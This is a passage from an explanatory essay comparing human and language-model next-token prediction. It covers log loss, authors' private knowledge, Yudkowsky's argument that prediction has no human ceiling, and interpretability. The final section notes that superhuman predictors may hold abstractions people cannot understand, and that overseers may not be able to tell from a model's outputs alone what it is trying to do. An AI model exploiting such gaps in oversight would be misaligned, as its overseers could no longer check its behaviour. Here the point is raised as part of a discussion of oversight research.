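$$L_{\text{reader}}=H(Y\mid C)+E_{\text{reader}},\qquad L_{\text{model}}=H(Y\mid C)+E_{\text{model}}$$

where $H(Y\mid C)$ is the entropy of the next token given the text, and $E$ is each predictor's excess loss. Subtracting one from the other removes the entropy:

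$$L_{\text{reader}}-L_{\text{model}}=E_{\text{reader}}-E_{\text{model}}$$

A model that beats readers therefore makes better use of the text they both see. The comparison doesn't involve the author's private state.

Someone who also knew $Z$, and gave the true probabilities, would have a log loss of $H(Y\mid C,Z)$. The difference between the two entropies is the conditional mutual information, which is never negative:

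$$I(Y;Z\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid C,Z)\ge 0$$

It is the number of bits that the author's private state adds to what the text already reveals about the next token.

Suppose many people write the words "My sister is called", and their sisters' names vary so much that even the best possible outsider has a log loss of 8 bits, as if choosing among 256 equally common names. With invented figures for the model and the reader, the scores might be:

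| Predictor | Log loss (bits) | Excess loss, given only the text (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 0 | – |
| Best possible outsider | 8 | 0 |
| Model | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Reader | 10 | 2 |

The model beats the reader by 1.5 bits, so it typically gives the right name almost three times as much probability as the reader does. It is still 8.5 bits behind the author, and further training could close at most half a bit of that gap.

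An author predicts their own text better than a model because they know things the model doesn't, not because they are more skilled. A five-year-old, for example, can predict her sister's name better than any model that hasn't seen it. So neither losing to the author nor beating a reader shows whether a model has more or less ability than that person.

Authors can also be bad at predicting themselves. If an author's excess loss is $E_{\text{author}}$, the model wins when

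$$E_{\text{author}}>I(Y;Z\mid C)+E_{\text{model}}$$

A language model is unlikely to out-predict an author on the word they are about to type, but it could do so further ahead, especially with habits that people don't notice in themselves. Someone might begin a third of their emails with "So" and believe they hardly ever do. A model that has seen a hundred of those emails would predict the opening of the next one better than they would.

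The author's private state $Z$ helps a lot in predicting some tokens and hardly at all in predicting others. Almost every author writes "beans" after "spill the", so knowing $Z$ adds very little. If the letter has already mentioned the sister's name, that part of $Z$ is in the text, and a model with exact recall can nearly match the author.

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, calls a text sufficient when $I(Y;Z\mid C)$ is close to zero, and uses a toy example to show what happens when it isn't. An imaginary source writes only 0s and 1s, in one of two modes. In one mode the digits strictly alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin flip. A predictor sees the digits but not the mode. Suppose the recent digits happen to have alternated, and the predictor correctly calculates a 90% chance that the source is in the alternating mode. It then gives the alternating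 continuation a probability of

$$0.9\times1+0.1\times0.5=0.95$$

If the source is flipping coins, that continuation comes up only half the time. The predictor's expected log loss is then 2.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows the mode. Averaged over both modes, it is 0.29 bits, compared with 0.10. More data or a bigger model wouldn't help, because 95% is the right probability for anyone who sees only the digits.

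Outside information would help, but Corielli derives that a hint makes the correct mode the more probable one only if the hint's reliability exceeds the probability that the predictor gave to the wrong mode. In the example, a hint that is right 80% of the time lowers the probability of the alternating mode from 90% to 69%, and the hint would have to be right more than 90% of the time to bring it below half. A model with access to an author's notes or calendar gets such hints. A test that gave them to the model but not to readers would mostly measure access to information.

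### Good predictions from a poor writer

People have drawn two seemingly opposed conclusions from the fact that small models out-predict readers. One is that superhuman prediction requires less ability than it seems to. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Models like GPT-2 predict web text better than readers do.
2. The same models write less coherently than people do.
3. If predicting better than people required more general ability than people have, a model that did the first could not be so poor at the second.

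So a model can be superhuman at prediction without being superhuman in general.

Shlegeris and colleagues explain that the two skills differ because a predictor has to give sensible probabilities to every plausible continuation, while a writer needs only one. Someone who always writes "coffee" after "She poured herself a cup of" produces good sentences. But if they gave "coffee" a probability of 99.9%, they would predict badly, because their surprisal would be at least about 10 bits whenever the author had chosen "tea".

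A predictor also has to learn habits of wording that don't affect the meaning. According to *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a network trained only to write coherently could ignore them, so it would write better than a predictor with the same number of parameters, though it would predict worse. The post adds that next-token prediction is probably an inefficient way to teach a model useful skills, but that it is still the best way to start because text is so cheap.

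This explanation is plausible, but the Redwood researchers did not test it. A test would need two networks of the same size, one trained to predict all continuations and the other to produce a single good continuation. It isn't obvious how to train the second network without a better writer to supply the examples.

The first premise is somewhat doubtful for GPT-2 small, since a practiced player might beat it. But the argument holds for GPT-J, since few people would say that GPT-J writes better than a competent adult.

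A bigger limitation is that readers set a low bar. GPT-2 shows that a model can pass readers without much general ability, but it doesn't show how much ability a model needs to go far beyond them. Suppose that one token in 200 depends on difficult reasoning, that a person who can do the reasoning has a surprisal of 0.1 bits on those tokens, and that a model that can't has 5 bits. The model's failures cost it

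$$\frac{5-0.1}{200}\approx0.025\ \text{bits per token}$$

If the model is half a bit better on all the other tokens, its average loss is much lower even if it fails on every difficult one. But once it has learned nearly everything about dates, names and stock phrases, the difficult tokens make up a growing share of its remaining excess loss, so further progress depends more on reasoning.

### Single tokens and whole texts

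The 2022 blog post called large models "wildly superhuman at language modeling", which led to a long argument in the comments. One commenter thought the phrase would mislead most people, because developers want models to write text, not to predict someone else's. If a robot learned tennis by predicting expert players' muscle movements, most people would call it human-level when it played as well as a person, even if it had out-predicted people long before. The commenter proposed testing models on long sequences instead, and counting a model as human-level when judges can't tell its articles from real ones.

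Another commenter replied that models would also beat people on long sequences if the score is the probability they give to actual texts. Since the surprisals of the tokens add up to the surprisal of the whole text, a predictor with lower average surprisal per token also has lower surprisal on the whole text. Writing a novel is a separate task, just as composing music differs from playing someone else's piece.

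The critic answered that an expert's article would be far more probable than a model's under the true distribution of articles, since that distribution consists of what people write. The models of 2022 tended to become incoherent over a few pages and produce text that no person would have written. The other commenter objected that this standard makes people unbeatable by definition, because no model can be better than a particular person at producing whatever that person produces.

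The two commenters had different quantities in mind. If $p$ is the distribution of human texts and $q$ the model's distribution, they are

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\log_2 q(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,\log_2 p(x)$$

The expression on the left scores how well the model predicts human texts, and is the log loss. The one on the right scores how plausible the model's own texts are as human writing. A model can do well on the left and badly on the right. Suppose a model is perfect except that at each token it gives 1% of its probability to absurd continuations. This raises its log loss by only

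$$-\log_2 0.99\approx0.0145\ \text{bits per token}$$

which would hardly show next to its lead over readers. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens by sampling from its own probabilities, the chance that it never picks an absurd one is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

Neither quantity is much use for judging whether models exceed authors, because both treat human text as the standard. An article better than anything a person would write would score badly on the right-hand measure. To show that a model has more ability than an author, researchers need a test whose standard doesn't depend on human text, such as whether a proof is correct or a program runs.

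The same concern about accumulating errors came up in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. One commenter defended an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. During training, a model sees only text that people wrote, but when it generates, it sees more and more of its own output, which is slightly different. It therefore moves away from the kind of text it can predict. For example, a model commenting on a chess game may write that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, but the model treats the statement as true, and its later analysis gets worse.

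Others replied that people also make slips and then correct them, and that a model could do the same. One person had asked ChatGPT whether its chess moves were legal and found that it almost never recognized the illegal ones. Another suggested playing several games in a row with the model to see whether the later ones got worse.

Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, separate two problems that critics often conflate. The first is that an accurate next-token predictor can accumulate errors when it generates text. The second, which they show occurs for some tasks, is that training can fail to produce an accurate predictor. By contrast, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, argue mathematically that training on the next token can also teach a model the long-range structure of documents.

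Models have become much better at long tasks since 2023. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) estimates that a week with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produces more software than a week of full-time work by a junior developer. This progress is hard to reconcile with the view that errors inevitably build up over long outputs. It doesn't show that training on prediction alone would have been enough, because developers also train current models in other ways, such as rewarding them for completing tasks.

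### A training task without a human ceiling

The other conclusion that people draw concerns the future. Many people assume that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it, because imitating them would never require more. Yudkowsky's post is a reply to this. His reasoning, and the way the guessing games bear on it, can be set out as follows:

1. Training rewards a model for giving more probability to the actual next token, and this reward runs out only when the model's log loss reaches the entropy of the text.
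2. Predicting some texts takes more ability than writing them did.
3. So a model with exactly the abilities of the authors could still reduce its log loss by becoming more capable.
4. Small models have already passed readers, and larger ones have kept improving, so training does in fact push past a human level of prediction.

The first three premises come from Yudkowsky and don't depend on any experiment with people. The fourth comes from the guessing games.

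Yudkowsky's clearest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list picked two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes are 1,024 bits long, a predictor that can't factor the product has a surprisal of about 1,000 bits on the first prime. The true entropy is at most 1 bit, because the product determines both primes and leaves only their order uncertain.

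The author has a huge advantage both here and with the sister's name, but the outsider's loss is of a different kind. The text doesn't contain the sister's name, so the loss there is mostly entropy, which no predictor could remove. The loss on the primes is almost all excess loss, because the product determines them and a sufficiently capable predictor could work them out. Training can reward a model only for reducing excess loss, so it rewards getting better at arithmetic but not learning facts about strangers that the text doesn't reveal.

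Most real cases lie between these two. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example, credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case notes on patients with a new disease. The doctors don't understand the disease. They only record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict "fever", a model has to work out something about how the disease progresses. It can't predict everything, because some of what happens to a patient is chance, but with enough case notes it might learn a theory of the disease that none of the doctors had.

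An earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, makes the same point with chess. If the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, predicting the moves well requires playing at Stockfish's level, even if a person uploaded the games. The author suggests thinking of internet text as written by the whole universe, with people as the parts that touch the keyboard. As further examples, commenters gave records of stock prices and the results sections of scientific papers, which would be unnecessary if people could predict them.

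Yudkowsky also points out that authors may spend hours or days on a text that a model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token. Authors also make mistakes, which a model has to predict even if it isn't prone to them itself. Similarly, a good actor can play an absent-minded professor without being absent-minded, but has to know what the professor would forget.

The guessing games add less to this argument than they seem to. Models kept improving after they passed human readers, but on ordinary text the improvement comes largely from facts, exact recall and habits of wording. This shows that training keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the level of readers, but not that it produces better reasoning. Log loss also can't show a model approaching and passing the author's level, because no value on its scale corresponds to the author's ability. A brilliant novelist and a mediocre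 writer could have the same log loss when predicting a stranger's blog.

### Objections to the no-ceiling argument

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that a model's task is harder than being a human. In the most detailed objection, a commenter called this claim a category error. According to one influential theory, human brains also learn by predicting, but they predict sensory input. Predicting that input perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, since it could require understanding nearly everything. For example, analyzing the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson means predicting what a very complicated detector will show. In the commenter's view, people and models differ in their data, architecture and resources rather than in how hard their tasks are.

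The same commenter noted that setting someone a hard task doesn't make them smarter. Offering a person a million dollars to solve a famous mathematical problem in five minutes doesn't make them better at mathematics. So we can't infer what any actual model will learn from the difficulty of perfect prediction.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human isn't enough to solve the model's task. He was answering people who thought that imitating human text had a built-in limit, and he agreed that a comparison of the two tasks in the abstract would be false. A later reviewer of the post thought he had defended a weaker claim than the one he had made, and preferred the chess version of the argument. Another reviewer defended him by distinguishing the lowest possible loss from the direction training pushes. The lowest loss may be far out of reach for any real network, but the argument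 requires only that small improvements to a model about as capable as a person would still reduce its loss.

That defense is right about the direction in which training pushes a model, but the strength of the push also matters. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that can read someone's entire social media history and give a 20% probability to the next nonsense word they make up. A model with limited capacity would be unlikely to develop such a skill, because it would rarely help. Suppose the skill saves 10 bits on one token in ten million, while better comma prediction saves 0.01 bits on one token in twenty. The skill lowers log loss by a millionth of a bit per token, and better comma prediction lowers it by 500 times as much. Training favors whatever reduces the average loss most for the capacity it uses, so a rare and difficult ability may appear only in a much larger model.

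Some commenters doubted that existing architectures could ever become such good predictors, and saw no point in discussing what a near-perfect one could do. One defender answered that Yudkowsky was only rebutting the claim that models can't exceed people, and didn't need to show that they would.

A model with more ability than its authors might not show it when it writes. If it predicted a mediocre chess player perfectly and then generated that player's moves, it would play mediocre chess. The Maia programs, which learn to predict the moves of players at a given rating, may be an exception here too. According to a commenter on the chess post, they can play noticeably better than those players, at least at the lower ratings. This is probably because they choose the most common move, which leaves out most individual blunders, as the group's vote did in the podcast experiment. This is a modest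 way to exceed the players, since it combines abilities they already have.

More recent versions of the argument mostly address people who dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that prediction describes how a model learns, not how it thinks. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. Training likewise selects a network for predicting tokens, but what happens inside the network may look quite different from prediction. This is a good reason not to infer a model's limits from the name of its task, or its abilities from its prediction score.

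What prediction alone can produce has also come to matter less in practice. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post noted in 2024 that developers now train models on generated data and human feedback as well as on human text. If a current model does something no author could, the extra training may be the reason.

### What this means for inspecting models

Shlegeris and colleagues draw a lesson for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers in this field often try to work out what a part of a network responds to by collecting the texts that activate it. If the model predicts text better than the researcher does, it has probably learned things about the text that the researcher doesn't know. For example, a researcher might find no pattern in the news stories that strongly activate a component because they don't know that one agency always puts the day of the week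 before the verb.

They connect this with a suggestion by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, which Evan Hubinger described in 2019. Olah thought that models might become easier to understand as they approach human ability, because they would learn the same clear concepts that people use, and harder to understand again once they surpass it. If current models are superhuman at next-token prediction, they may already have passed the point where they are easiest to understand. One of the Redwood researchers added in the comments that even small models probably contain abstractions that people can't easily understand.

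Alexander gives an example of an unfamiliar abstraction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains, something readers don't do. Claude represents the count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions, and compares it with the line width by rotating one such curve against another.

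But the researchers did work this out, which suggests that a superhuman skill can still be understandable. Induction heads are an even better example, because they give a model a memory for exact wording that people can't match, yet their basic operation takes one sentence to explain. A model can therefore predict better than a reader by applying simple operations to more text than a person could remember, and researchers may find those operations easier to understand than Olah's curve would suggest. The harder cases are probably those in which the model's advantage is knowledge, since a researcher who doesn't know a fact can't easily recognize that a component encodes it.

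The finding also makes it harder to check a model from the outside. A commenter who had played the perplexity game observed that people can't tell from a model's predictions alone whether it is trying to predict the next token. When a model gives an unexpected word a high probability, the person checking it may not know whether the prediction reflects a real pattern or a mistake. Comparing the predictions with the actual words settles this for existing text, but there is nothing to compare them with when the model generates the text itself.
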